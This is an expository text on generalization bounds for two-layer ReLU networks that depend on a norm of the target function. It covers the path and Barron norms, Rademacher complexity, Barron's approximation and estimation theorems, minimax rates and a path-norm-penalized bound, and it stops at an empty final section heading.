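# Generalization bounds that depend on a norm of the target function

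## Two-layer networks, test error and the two kinds of bound

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a trained model's error on new data. Most such bounds for neural networks depend on a measure of the network itself, such as the number of weights or their size after training. A smaller family depends on a norm of the target, the function that generated the labels. A norm is a single number that measures a function's size or roughness. If the target's norm is small, these bounds guarantee a small test error, and anyone who knows the norm can calculate the guarantee before training. The theory is most developed for networks with one hidden layer, which are simple enough for complete proofs but still show the behaviour that makes generalization hard to explain.

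### The network, the target and the risks

Training starts from n pairs (x_i, y_i), independent draws from one distribution. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and each label is y = f\*(x) + noise, where f\* is the target function. A two-layer network of width m computes

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1 · x) + a_2 σ(w_2 · x) + … + a_m σ(w_m · x).

Hidden unit k has a vector of input weights w_k and one output weight a_k. The activation σ is usually the ReLU, max(t, 0). A ReLU unit is zero on one side of a hyperplane and rises linearly on the other, so the network is a sum of m hinges. (If the first coordinate of every x equals 1, the hinges need not pass through the origin.)

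A loss function scores each prediction against its label. *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2018) uses half the squared difference. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n training pairs, and the population risk is the expected loss on a fresh pair from the same distribution. Test error, the average loss on held-out data, estimates the population risk. The generalization gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk. With the squared loss and noise that averages to zero, the population risk is half the mean squared distance between f and f\*, plus half the variance of the noise. No method can remove the noise term, so the only way to lower the population risk is to bring f closer to f\*.

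### Where the error comes from

Let F be the set of functions that the network can represent, or some smaller set to which training keeps it. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, split the excess population risk, meaning the amount above the lowest achievable value, into pieces with different causes:

- The approximation error is the excess risk of the best function in F. It is large when nothing in F resembles the target.
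- The estimation error is the largest difference between empirical and population risk over all of F. It comes from having only n samples.
- The optimization error is the amount by which the trained network's empirical risk exceeds the lowest empirical risk in F.

The excess population risk is at most the approximation error plus twice the estimation error plus the optimization error. To see why, let g be the function in F with the lowest population risk. The trained network's population risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most the estimation error, and its empirical risk exceeds that of g by at most the optimization error. The empirical risk of g exceeds g's population risk by at most the estimation error, and g's population risk exceeds the optimum by the approximation error.

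For a function chosen before seeing the data, the average over n samples differs from the expectation by roughly √(variance/n), and no supremum is needed. This argument fails for the trained function because its weights depend on the sample. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with an example due to Runge, in which a high-degree polynomial through evenly spaced points of 1/(1 + 25x²) has zero error at the points and very large error between some of them. Since nobody knows how to track the dependence between weights and sample directly, the usual approach is to bound the largest difference over all of F, even though training returns a single function.

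How fast the worst deviation shrinks with the sample size n depends heavily on F. The 2020 review compares two classes. If F contains every function whose slope is at most 1, the worst deviation shrinks like n^(−1/d), so in ten dimensions it takes on the order of 10^10 samples to reach 0.1. If F contains the functions whose Barron norm is at most 1 (roughly, functions built from hidden units with small coefficients), the worst deviation shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension, and on the order of a hundred samples are enough. Constants change these figures but don't remove the large gap between them.

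### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity is the standard tool for bounding the gap between training and test error for all functions in a class F at once. It measures how well the best function in F can match random noise. Let s_1, …, s_n be independent signs, one for each sample point x_i, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. For each draw of the signs, take the maximum over f in F of the average of s_i f(x_i). The Rademacher complexity Rad(F) is the expected value of this maximum over the signs and, in the theorem below, over the sample too.

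The theorem, in the form that E and colleagues use in the 2018 paper, runs as follows. Suppose every function in F takes values between −B and B. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in F satisfies

|sample average of f − expectation of f| ≤ 2 Rad(F) + B √(2 ln(2/δ) / n).

To bound the risk, one applies this inequality to the networks' losses instead of their outputs. A loss that changes at most A times as fast as the prediction multiplies the complexity by at most A. The last term, the confidence term, is about 0.03 when B = 1, δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, so for samples of ordinary size the bound depends almost entirely on Rad(F).

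Suppose n = 100 and F contains only h and −h, where h(x) is +1 when the first coordinate of x is positive and −1 otherwise. Against random signs, the better of the two has an average match of about 0.08, so the theorem limits the deviation to 0.16 plus the confidence term. Now let F contain every function with values +1 and −1. Whatever the random signs are, some function in F matches all hundred of them, so the complexity is 1 and the bound is at least 2. This bound is vacuous because two numbers between −1 and 1 never differ by more than 2.

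The theorem's large bound is justified for that class, which contains a function equal to +1 on the hundred sample points and −1 everywhere else. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, this function's sample average is 1 and its expectation is −1. A companion inequality in the 2020 review shows that, in general, the worst deviation in F is at least half the Rademacher complexity, minus a confidence term. So high complexity means that some function in F deviates a lot, but training does not necessarily return that function. Most of the later argument about neural networks is about whether it does.

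### The path norm

One way to get a class of low complexity without limiting the number of hidden units is to limit the size of the weights. The path norm of a two-layer network is

|a_1| ‖w_1‖₁ + |a_2| ‖w_2‖₁ + … + |a_m| ‖w_m‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. Take a network with two inputs and three hidden units:

f(x) = 2σ(x₁ − x₂) − 3σ(0.5x₁ + x₂) + σ(−x₁).

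The units contribute 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, 3 × (0.5 + 1) = 4.5 and 1 × 1 = 1, so the path norm is 9.5. The name refers to an equivalent calculation, which *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes for networks of any depth. This calculation multiplies the weights along each path from an input coordinate through a hidden unit to the output, then adds up the absolute values of the products. Here that gives 2 + 2 + 1.5 + 3 + 1 = 9.5.

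The path norm multiplies the weights along a path because of a symmetry of the ReLU. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, point out that scaling a unit's incoming weights up by any positive factor and its outgoing weight down by the same factor doesn't change the function. In the example, replacing 2σ(x₁ − x₂) by 0.2σ(10x₁ − 10x₂) leaves f unchanged. The sum of squared weights in that unit rises from 6 to about 200, while the path norm stays at 4.

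The path norm is still a property of the weights, not of the function. Adding the units 5σ(x₁) and −5σ(x₁) to the example leaves f unchanged, because they cancel, but raises the path norm to 19.5. *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same point and treats the path norm as a discrete version of the Barron norm. To get a norm of the function itself, one has to take the smallest path norm over all the ways of writing the function as a network. The Barron norm does this with infinitely many hidden units allowed.

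What makes the path norm useful is its effect on complexity. If the input coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the class of two-layer networks with path norm at most Q has Rademacher complexity at most

2Q √(2 ln(2d) / n).

E and colleagues take this bound from Neyshabur and coauthors. The width m does not appear in it, so the bound on the richness of the class of networks with path norm 5 is the same whether they have ten hidden units or a million.

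### Bounds before training and bounds after it

The 2018 paper borrows its main distinction from numerical analysis. The finite element method solves a differential equation approximately by dividing the domain into small pieces, and engineers have long used two sorts of error estimate for it. Write f\* for the true solution and f̂ for the computed one, with n now standing for the fineness of the approximation. An a priori estimate has the form

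‖f̂ − f\*‖ ≤ C n^(−α) ‖f\*‖,

and an a posteriori estimate has the form

‖f̂ − f\*‖ ≤ C n^(−β) ‖f̂‖,

where the norms on the two sides may be of different kinds. The right-hand side of the a priori estimate contains the unknown true solution, so one can state it before computing anything. The a posteriori estimate contains the computed solution, which is available only at the end.

For neural networks, the target corresponds to the true solution and the trained network to the computed one. An a priori bound limits the population risk in terms of the target's norm, the sample size and the width. A typical a posteriori bound limits the generalization gap by the norm of the trained weights divided by √n. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives an a posteriori bound that uses the path norm of the difference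 between the final and initial weights. Some bounds that can be computed before training do not contain a norm of the target. For example, Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, obtain coefficients that are explicit before training by estimating the moments of the stochastic gradient method.

An a priori bound depends on the norm of the target function, which E and colleagues concede in their 2020 review is unknown in practice, because the target is unknown. Estimating the norm from the trained network doesn't give a rigorous bound, since the network is only one of many ways to write a function. An a posteriori bound can be computed from the trained network, but it covers only the gap between training and test error. One can always prove such a bound by choosing a very strong norm, but the class of functions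 for which that norm is small may then contain none that fit the data. An a priori bound has to include this approximation error, while an a posteriori bound leaves it out.

### The random-label experiment

One experiment shows why people want bounds that include the target or the labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same optimizer and settings. One network had a single hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and 1,209,866 parameters, about 24 per training image.

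| Network, no explicit regularization | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 512 units | true | 100.0% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |

Chance accuracy is 10%. The two-layer network is a poor image classifier, with a gap of about 49 points on true labels and about 89 on random labels. A bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture, the number of samples, the images and the training procedure has the same value in both runs. To be valid for random labels, that value must be at least 89 points, which makes the bound nearly useless for true labels. Zhang and colleagues make this argument using Rademacher complexity, which is close to 1 for a class of networks that fits random labels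 almost perfectly. This is the vacuous case above.

Their paper also has a short proof that, for any n distinct points in d dimensions and any labels, some two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights fits the labels exactly. We pick a direction in which the n points have distinct projections and sort the points along it. We then put one hinge just before each projected point, so that the first point activates one hinge, the second activates two, and so on. Finally, we set the output weights in order. The first weight fits the first label, and each later weight fits the next label without changing the earlier ones. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights. The network in the table has nearly twelve times as many.

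Limiting the path norm can prevent a network from fitting noise, because fitting noise requires a large path norm. An exact fit to random ±1 labels has an average match of 1 with them, so the complexity bound implies that the smallest path norm that achieves it is, on average, at least √(n / (8 ln(2d))). With n = 50,000, d = 2,352 and inputs between −1 and 1, this lower bound is about 27, and it doubles whenever the sample size quadruples. If the labels instead come without noise from a target consisting of one hidden unit with a = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 1, a network of path norm 1 fits them exactly at every sample size.

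### What an explanation by the target's norm has to contain

That contrast suggests how the norm of a target might explain good generalization. The explanation requires that the target has a small norm, that the training method finds a fit whose norm is also small, and that fits of small norm generalize. The first claim controls the approximation error, the second concerns optimization, and the third concerns estimation, which the Rademacher theorem addresses. The explanation fails if any of the three is false. For instance, the hinge construction would perfectly fit labels from a one-unit target with weights unrelated to that unit.

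The norm also has to be fixed beforehand for a small value to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the minimum-norm solution of a linear system, first on raw pixels and then after a wavelet transform of the images. The norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. The transform changed the features, and therefore what the norm measured.

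The claim about the target tends to go unstated. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, examine explanations on which training favors "simple" functions, often meaning low-norm ones, among those that fit the data perfectly. They know of no theorem showing that a single fitted function will perform well on new data because its norm is low. Norm-based bounds apply to the class of all functions below a given norm, and preferring low norm is good only if low-norm functions can solve the problem. An a priori bound at least makes that assumption explicit by including the norm of f\* in the formula. Theorists can often calculate or estimate this norm for a target they have written down, but nobody knows it for the function that assigns the right label to a photograph.

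## Barron's bound from the Fourier transform of the target

In the early 1990s the statistician Andrew Barron proved an a priori bound that measures a target by how strongly it oscillates. The measure comes from the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a superposition of waves:

f\*(x) = ∫ A(ω) cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) dω.

Each frequency ω is a vector of d numbers. Its direction is the direction in which the wave varies, and its length |ω| is how fast the wave oscillates. A(ω) ≥ 0 is the size of the wave and θ(ω) its phase. The Fourier-moment norm of the target is

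C = ∫ |ω| A(ω) dω,

the total size of the waves, with each wave weighted by its frequency. A wave of size A and frequency ω has slope at most |ω|A, so the slope of f\* never exceeds C. The converse fails, since some functions with bounded slope have infinite C. Shifting the target leaves C unchanged, and squeezing it to f\*(10x) multiplies C by 10.

Constant functions have C = 0, so C is only a seminorm. Later authors replace |ω| with (1 + |ω|)^s, where a larger s penalizes high frequencies more, and call the result the spectral Barron norm. *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) compares it with the Barron norm, which measures a network's weights instead of the target's frequencies.

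### The approximation theorem

A sigmoid is a bounded activation function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. The step function is one example. Another is σ(t) − σ(t − 1), a difference of two ReLU units that rises from 0 to 1 in a straight ramp, so a result about m sigmoid units also covers ReLU networks with 2m units. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that for every width m, and every probability distribution of inputs on a ball of radius r, some network f_m with m sigmoid units and a constant term satisfies

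mean of (f\*(x) − f_m(x))² ≤ (2rC)² / m.

The absolute values of this network's output weights sum to at most 2rC. The dimension d does not appear in the formula. The distribution can be the one that generates new inputs, in which case the left side is an approximation error. It can also put equal weight on the n training inputs, and the theorem then bounds the smallest training error on noiseless labels.

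The proof first writes f\* as an average of hidden units and then samples from that average. Subtracting the value at the origin, then multiplying and dividing by |ω|/C, gives

f\*(x) − f\*(0) = ∫ g_ω(x) p(ω) dω,

with p(ω) = |ω| A(ω) / C and g_ω(x) = (C/|ω|) [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)].

The function p is nonnegative and integrates to 1, so it is a probability density over frequencies, and f\* − f\*(0) is an average of the waves g_ω. The factor C/|ω| gives every wave the same maximum slope, C.

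Each wave varies only along one direction, where the position z = ω·x/|ω| runs from −r to r, and the wave is zero at z = 0. We approximate it by a staircase that starts at z = 0 and extends both ways. Since the slope is at most C, the heights of the stairs between 0 and r add up to at most rC, and so do those between 0 and −r. Each stair is a step function of a linear function of x, which is a hidden unit with a step activation. As the stairs get finer, the staircases converge to the wave, so the wave is a limit of averages of step units whose output weights are at most 2rC in absolute value.

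A very steep sigmoid is close to a step everywhere except near the jump, and one can place the jumps where inputs have probability zero. This puts f\* − f\*(0) in the closure of the convex hull of sigmoid units with output weights up to 2rC. (The convex hull of a set of functions contains all weighted averages of its members, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.)

The rest of the proof is a sampling argument that Barron credits to Bernard Maurey, usually known as Maurey's lemma. Suppose a function f is a weighted average of functions g_1, g_2, …, possibly very many, each with mean square at most b². If we treat the weights as probabilities and draw m of the functions independently, the expected value of their plain average is f. The expected squared distance of this average from f is the variance of a single draw divided by m, which is at most b²/m. At least one possible draw does no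 worse than the expectation, so there is a set of m functions whose average has squared error at most b²/m. Setting b = 2rC gives Barron's theorem.

The accuracy of an opinion poll similarly depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. Here the country corresponds to the space of all hidden units, which grows enormously with d, but the variance of one draw depends only on the height of a unit. It is essential that the units can be chosen after seeing the target. Barron showed that with m functions fixed beforehand, the worst squared error over the class cannot fall faster than (1/m)^(2/d).

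Maurey's lemma shows that good weights exist but doesn't give a way to find them, because the sampling probabilities depend on the unknown target. Building on a result of Lee Jones, Barron showed that adding units one at a time still gives an error of order 1/m, as long as each new unit is nearly the best available. Finding such a unit is still a hard optimization problem that the theorem leaves open, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably solves it in time polynomial in d.

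### A cosine and a Gaussian

For the target f\*(x) = cos(ω·x) on the unit ball with |ω| = 10, C = 10 because the target is a single wave with amplitude 1 and frequency 10. The bound is then (2 × 1 × 10)²/m = 400/m. A network that always outputs 0 has squared error at most 1, so the bound is uninformative until m exceeds 400. Guaranteeing a squared error of 0.01 takes 40,000 units.

The target needs far fewer units. It varies in only one direction, with slope at most 10, so a staircase of m evenly spaced steps along that direction stays within 10/m of it everywhere. The squared error is then at most 100/m², so 100 units bring it to 0.01. Independent draws waste units because some land on nearly the same step and leave gaps elsewhere. But the theorem has to cover every target with the same C, and for the hardest of these the waste is small when d is large. Barron cites a result that no worst-case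 guarantee for sigmoid networks can improve on the rate (1/m)^(1+2/d), which is (1/m)^1.02 for d = 100.

The second target is a Gaussian bump, f\*(x) = exp(−|x|²/2). The sizes A(ω) of its waves are the joint density of d independent standard normal variables, so C is the average length of a standard normal vector, which is at most √d. The bound becomes 4r²d/m, which is again 400/m on the unit ball in 100 dimensions. The bump falls only from 1 to 0.61 between the centre and the edge of this ball, so the constant 0.80 already approximates it with squared error below 0.04. The bound drops below 0.04 only when the network has more than about 10,000 units.

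### Adding the estimation error

A bound on the risk also has to pay for learning the weights from n samples. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, assumed inputs in the cube [−1, 1]^d and labels in a known bounded interval. On the cube, C uses the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ω in place of its length. The estimator is the network with the smallest empirical risk among those whose parameters lie on a finite grid. Its expected squared distance from f\* is at most of order

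C²/m + (md/n) log n.

The first term is the approximation error from the sampling argument. The second is the estimation error, which grows with the number of parameters. Suppose there are K candidate networks. The probability that a network whose risk exceeds the best one's by Δ has lower training error than the best one shrinks exponentially in nΔ. It is therefore unlikely that any of the K candidates does so once Δ is well above (ln K)/n. A network of width m has m(d + 2) + 1 parameters. For a grid fine enough to add no more than the approximation error, the number of values per parameter is polynomial in n, m, d and C. So ln K is of order md log n, and dividing by n gives the estimation term.

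Widening the network lowers the first term and raises the second. They are equal at

m = C √(n / (d log n)),

where the bound is of order C √((d log n)/n). The sample size enters as n^(−1/2) at every dimension, apart from the logarithm. One does not need to know C to get this rate: Barron shows that choosing both the width and the weight limit from the data, with a penalty for complexity, gives a bound of the same order.

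If both unstated constants equal 1 and the target is a cosine of frequency 10 along one coordinate axis, with d = 10, the two terms at the best width sum to 1.9 for 10,000 samples and 0.24 for a million. The best width for a million samples is about 850. Reducing the sum to 0.01 takes about 800 million samples. The constants in Barron's proof are larger than 1, so the bound actually requires more samples than this. Its rate is useful, but its values are far too large to be useful even for this simple target.

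### When the width exceeds the sample size

At m = n the estimation term is d log n, which exceeds 1 for any sample of three or more. The squared error of predictions and labels between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. The bound already becomes vacuous at a much smaller width, about n/(d log n). For the two-layer CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues, with m = 512, n = 50,000 and d = 2,352, the estimation term is about 260, and it falls to 1 only with two hidden units. Barron's analysis restricts the width to at most n/d, following the statistical rule that parameters should not outnumber samples.

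The estimation term also does not depend on the target, so a smaller C reduces only the C²/m term, which is already negligible in a very wide network. The bound therefore cannot explain why a network with more parameters than samples generalizes, even when C is small.

The penalty for extra width comes from the counting. Barron's estimator keeps the sum of the absolute output weights below a limit, and the proof could use that limit to control the estimation error. The average match between a network's outputs and a set of random signs is linear in the output weights. Among networks whose absolute output weights sum to at most C, the match is therefore largest when a single unit has all the weight. The Rademacher complexity of the class is then C times that of one unit, whatever the width. For step units, the complexity of the class is of order C√(d/n), which gives nearly the same final rate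 as before without the penalty for extra width.

### The best possible rate

Barron's 1994 theorem is an upper bound, so it leaves open whether another method could learn the same targets from fewer samples. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, settled the exponent in September 2026. They consider targets on the cube [0, 1]^d whose spectral Barron norm with smoothness s is at most 1, and labels with noise. For these targets, least squares over a class of deep, sparse ReLU networks has excess risk of order

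n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s))

times a power of log n. They also prove that no method of any kind can guarantee a faster rate over this class, again up to logarithms. Ma and Yang write that they know of no earlier generalization bounds for these functions, but Barron's 1994 theorem is one, for s = 1 and bounded labels.

Like Barron's bound, the upper bound balances approximation error against estimation error, but its approximation error is smaller. A sum of N suitably chosen cosines can approximate any target in the class with squared error of about N^(−1−2s/d), compared with N^(−1) for independently sampled cosines. Small deep ReLU networks of width 21 reproduce each cosine to high accuracy. Ignoring logarithms, the estimation error is N/n. It equals the approximation error at N = n^(d/(2d+2s)), which gives the stated exponent.

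The lower bound uses a large family of targets that are hard to tell apart. There are roughly R^d waves with whole-number frequencies up to R, and each can be scaled to have norm 1. Each subset of the scaled waves gives a different target in the class, equal to the sum of its members divided by R^d, and specifying the subset takes about R^d bits. The squared size of these targets is about R^(−d−2s), so n noisy labels provide roughly n R^(−d−2s) bits. When that is less than R^d, no method can identify the subset, and the squared error of any method stays near R^(−d−2s). Setting the two amounts of information equal gives n = R^(2d+2s), so the error has the same exponent as the upper bound.

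The table compares the exponent for s = 1 with the one for an ordinary smoothness class, in which the target's first derivatives have bounded mean square. The sample sizes are those at which the power of n reaches 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimension d | Exponent, spectral Barron class | Samples for 0.01 | Exponent, ordinary smoothness | Samples for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
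| 10 | 0.545 | 4,600 | 0.167 | 10^12 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 9,100 | 0.020 | 10^102 |

The new rate is clearly better than Barron's n^(−1/2) in two dimensions, but the two are almost the same in 100 dimensions, where Ma and Yang's lower bound rules out anything significantly faster. A rate near 1/n in high dimension requires a stronger assumption about the target than a finite C. Raising s helps only if s grows with the dimension. For example, the exponent reaches 0.75 when s = d.

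Much of the slowness comes from label noise. Voigtlaender (2022), in *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, studied the same kind of target with exact labels and with inputs that the method may choose. The best worst-case squared error is then of order n^(−1−2s/d), up to logarithms, which is n^(−1.02) for s = 1 and d = 100. With exact labels, a method can fit about as many cosines as there are samples, instead of the number close to √n that is best with noise in high dimension.

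Ma and Yang, like Barron, analyse the exact minimizer of the empirical risk and give no algorithm for finding it. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of nonzero weights in their networks grows like n^(d/(2d+2s)), which is slower than √n, so their theorem does not cover networks with more weights than samples.

### Where the dimension can hide

Although the rate does not depend on d, the constant C can. Barron warned in 1993 that C is often exponentially large in d, which makes a width proportional to C² impractically large. C is finite if all derivatives of the target up to order d/2 + 2 (rounded down) are square-integrable, but this order grows with the dimension and reaches 52 for d = 100. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) attributes the dimension-free rate to the condition on the target becoming stricter as d grows, so that the class does not become more complex.

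The cube [−1, 1]^d has corners at distance √d from the centre, so the smallest ball that contains it has r = √d. The bound can still be very loose with the norm that Barron uses for the cube. For the Gaussian bump in 100 dimensions, that norm is about 80, and with constants of 1 the 1994 bound falls below 1 only at around 45 million samples. But if the inputs are uniform on the cube, the bump is almost zero nearly everywhere, and predicting 0 for every input gives a mean squared error of about 2 × 10^(−13). C is computed from the whole function, regardless of where the inputs fall, so it can be large for a target that is trivial to predict.

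The constants and logarithms in the asymptotic theorems can also hide dependence on d. Voigtlaender does not study how the constants grow with d, and points out that the rate may take effect only beyond a sample size that grows quickly with d. In Ma and Yang's proof, the part of the network that computes ω·x for one cosine needs a separate chain of units for each of the d inputs, and the constant absorbs this factor of d. Their upper bound also contains log n to the power (7d + 12s)/(2d + 2s), which is about 3.5 for s = 1 and d = 100. Even with a constant of 1 and bounded noise, the full expression is then about 10 at a million samples and first drops below 1 near two billion. For d = 2, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 220 million samples. Some of the logarithmic factor is an artefact of the proof, and one can trade it against the rate. According to Voigtlaender, Klusowski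 and Barron later proved learning bounds whose rate in n is slower than that of 1994 but whose constants depend much more mildly on d.

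## A bound for networks trained with a path-norm penalty

Barron's 1994 bound grows with the number of parameters, so it is uninformative for very wide networks. In 2018, E and colleagues removed this dependence by adding a path-norm penalty to the training objective. In their bound, the estimation error depends on the Barron norm of the target, and the width appears only in the approximation error, which shrinks as the network gets wider.

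The inputs lie in [−1, 1]^d and the target takes values between 0 and 1. We clip the network's output to the same interval. The loss is half the squared difference, so it never exceeds 1/2, and for now the labels have no noise. The trained network is any minimizer of

J(θ) = empirical risk + λ (path norm + 1),

where θ stands for all the weights and λ > 0 is the penalty level. The "+ 1" only simplifies the proof.

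### The Barron norm

We can assume that every hidden unit has ‖w‖₁ = 1, because a ReLU unit lets us move the scale of w into the output weight. An infinitely wide network is then an average over units,

f(x) = ∫ a(w) σ(w·x) dπ(w),

where π is a probability distribution over input weights and a(w) is the output weight that goes with w. Many pairs (a, π) give the same function. The Barron norm γ(f) is the smallest root-mean-square value of a(w) over all such pairs.

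E and colleagues call this γ_2 and define γ_p similarly for other powers p. For the ReLU all these norms are equal, as Liu, Dadi and Cevher note in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*. To see why, take any representation and let A be the mean of |a(w)|. Reweight the distribution of w by |a(w)|/A, and give each unit the output weight A or −A, matching the sign of a(w). The function stays the same, and every power mean of the new weights' absolute values is A. So γ(f) is the smallest A for which f is an average of units with output weights ±A.

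For a finite network, γ is at most the path norm. For example, the three-unit network with path norm 9.5 is an average of its normalized units, taken with probabilities 4/9.5, 4.5/9.5 and 1/9.5 and output weights ±9.5, so its γ is at most 9.5. If we hold π fixed and minimize only over a(w), we get a kernel norm, which is never smaller than γ because γ also minimizes over π.

Curved targets need infinitely many units. Take f\*(x) = (1 + cos(10x₁))/2, a cosine of frequency 10 moved into the interval from 0 to 1. Along x₁, each hinge changes the slope of the function at one point t. A hinge that changes it by s costs s(1 + |t|), if we count the weight on the constant coordinate. The slope changes have to add up to the second derivative of the target, so γ is at least

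∫ |f\*''(t)| (1 + |t|) dt, from −1 to 1,

which is about 99. One more unit, for the constant, completes the representation, so γ(f\*) lies between 99 and 100.

The same construction works for a superposition of waves. Let M be the second Fourier moment, ∫ ‖ω‖₁² A(ω) dω. E and colleagues cite a result of Breiman, and of Klusowski and Barron, that γ(f) is at most a constant times M. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A priori generalization error for two-layer ReLU neural network*, write the representation out. After subtracting f(0) and the linear part x·∇f(0), the target is an average of hinges σ(±ω·x/‖ω‖₁ − t), with t between 0 and 1 and output weights of size at most 2M. Each hinge has input weights that sum to at most 2 in absolute value. Putting the constant and the linear part back gives

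γ(f) ≤ 4M + |f(0)| + 2‖∇f(0)‖₁.

For the cosine target M is 50 and the right side is 201, about twice the true value.

Barron's C, the first moment, is only 5 for this target. The norms differ so much because of the activation. Barron's theorem limits the output weights of sigmoid units but allows the sigmoids to be arbitrarily steep. A steep ramp made of two ReLU hinges needs large weights, which increase γ. So γ grows with the square of the frequency, while C grows linearly.

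Neither C nor M can be bounded in terms of the Barron norm. The hinge σ(x₁), a single ReLU neuron, has Barron norm at most 1, but its kink makes both C and M infinite, because a function with a finite first or second Fourier moment has continuous first derivatives. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, prove more generally that the space of functions for which a closely related norm is finite is larger than the space with a finite second Fourier moment. Their norm uses Euclidean lengths of w and leaves out the linear part.

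The definition relies on the scaling property of the ReLU. Scaling up w changes the shape of a sigmoid, tanh or GELU unit's output, and Lu and Zhang warn that a norm based only on parameter sizes can then degenerate. Their generalized norm assigns each unit φ(‖w‖₁ + |b|), where b is the unit's constant term and φ is an increasing function that grows at least as fast as the activation.

### The theorem and its proof

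Let λ_n = 4√(2 ln(2d)/n), and let γ̂ be the larger of 1 and γ(f\*). If λ ≥ λ_n, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

mean of (f̂(x) − f\*(x))² ≤ K [ γ(f\*)²/m + λγ̂ + (γ̂ + √ln(n/δ))/√n ],

where f̂ is the trained network and K is a universal constant. With λ = λ_n and a width of at least √n, the right side is of order n^(−1/2) up to logarithms. Barron's 1994 bound has nearly the same rate, but only at one best width. Here the width can be a million times the sample size, and d has shrunk to ln(2d).

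The proof compares the trained network with a reference network that plays no part in training. To build the reference network, we draw m units from the best representation of f\* and average them, as in Barron's sampling argument. The expected squared error is at most γ²/m and the expected path norm is at most γ. By Markov's inequality, the squared error is at least 3γ²/m with probability at most 1/3, and the path norm is at least 2γ with probability at most 1/2. These probabilities add up to less than 1, so some draw has squared error at most 3γ²/m and path norm at most 2γ. The factors 3 and 2 are unnecessary. If all output weights are ±γ, every draw has path norm γ, and some draw has squared error at most γ²/m because the expected error does. *A Priori Estimates for Classification Problems Using Neural Networks* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) states the theorem with these better constants.

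Next comes the Rademacher complexity of the networks with path norm at most Q. The average match between such a network and random signs s_i is

Σ_k a_k ‖w_k‖₁ × (1/n) Σ_i s_i σ(u_k · x_i), where u_k = w_k/‖w_k‖₁.

The absolute values of the coefficients a_k‖w_k‖₁ sum to at most Q, so the match is at most Q times the largest absolute match of any single unit. As with Barron's class, this bound does not depend on the width.

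Dropping the absolute value introduces a factor of 2. Because the ReLU has slope at most 1, a standard lemma allows us to replace each σ(u·x_i) by u·x_i without lowering the expected maximum. The maximum over ‖u‖₁ ≤ 1 is then reached when u puts all its weight on one coordinate. It is therefore the largest of 2d averages, one for each coordinate and one for its negative, and the input dimension d enters the bound only through this count. Each average is over n numbers between −1 and 1, multiplied by random signs. The expected maximum is at most √(2 ln(2d)/n), so the complexity is at most 2Q√(2 ln(2d)/n).

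The clipped loss changes at most as fast as the prediction, so the Rademacher theorem bounds the generalization gap by λ_n Q plus a confidence term. This is where λ_n comes from. Nobody knows the trained network's path norm in advance, so E and colleagues apply the bound for Q = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with failure probabilities that add up to δ. For every network at once, the gap is then at most

λ_n (path norm + 1) + a confidence term.

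So far this is an a posteriori bound. To make it a priori, we use the fact that the trained network minimizes J, so its score is no worse than the reference network's. The penalty is part of the score, and therefore

λ × (path norm of f̂) ≤ (empirical risk of the reference) + λ × (path norm of the reference).

Dividing by λ shows that the trained network's path norm is at most roughly γ(f\*) plus γ(f\*)²/(λm), where the second term shrinks as the network widens. The paper's bound has larger constants, and its leading term is 8γ̂.

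The last step chains the inequalities. The population risk of f̂ is at most its empirical risk plus λ_n(path norm + 1), and because λ ≥ λ_n, this is at most J(f̂), apart from the confidence term. J(f̂) is at most J of the reference network, which E and colleagues bound by

3γ(f\*)²/m + 8λγ̂ + a confidence term.

The trained weights have disappeared from the bound. The target's norm enters it twice, through the reference network's error and through its path norm.

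### The bound for 60,000 images

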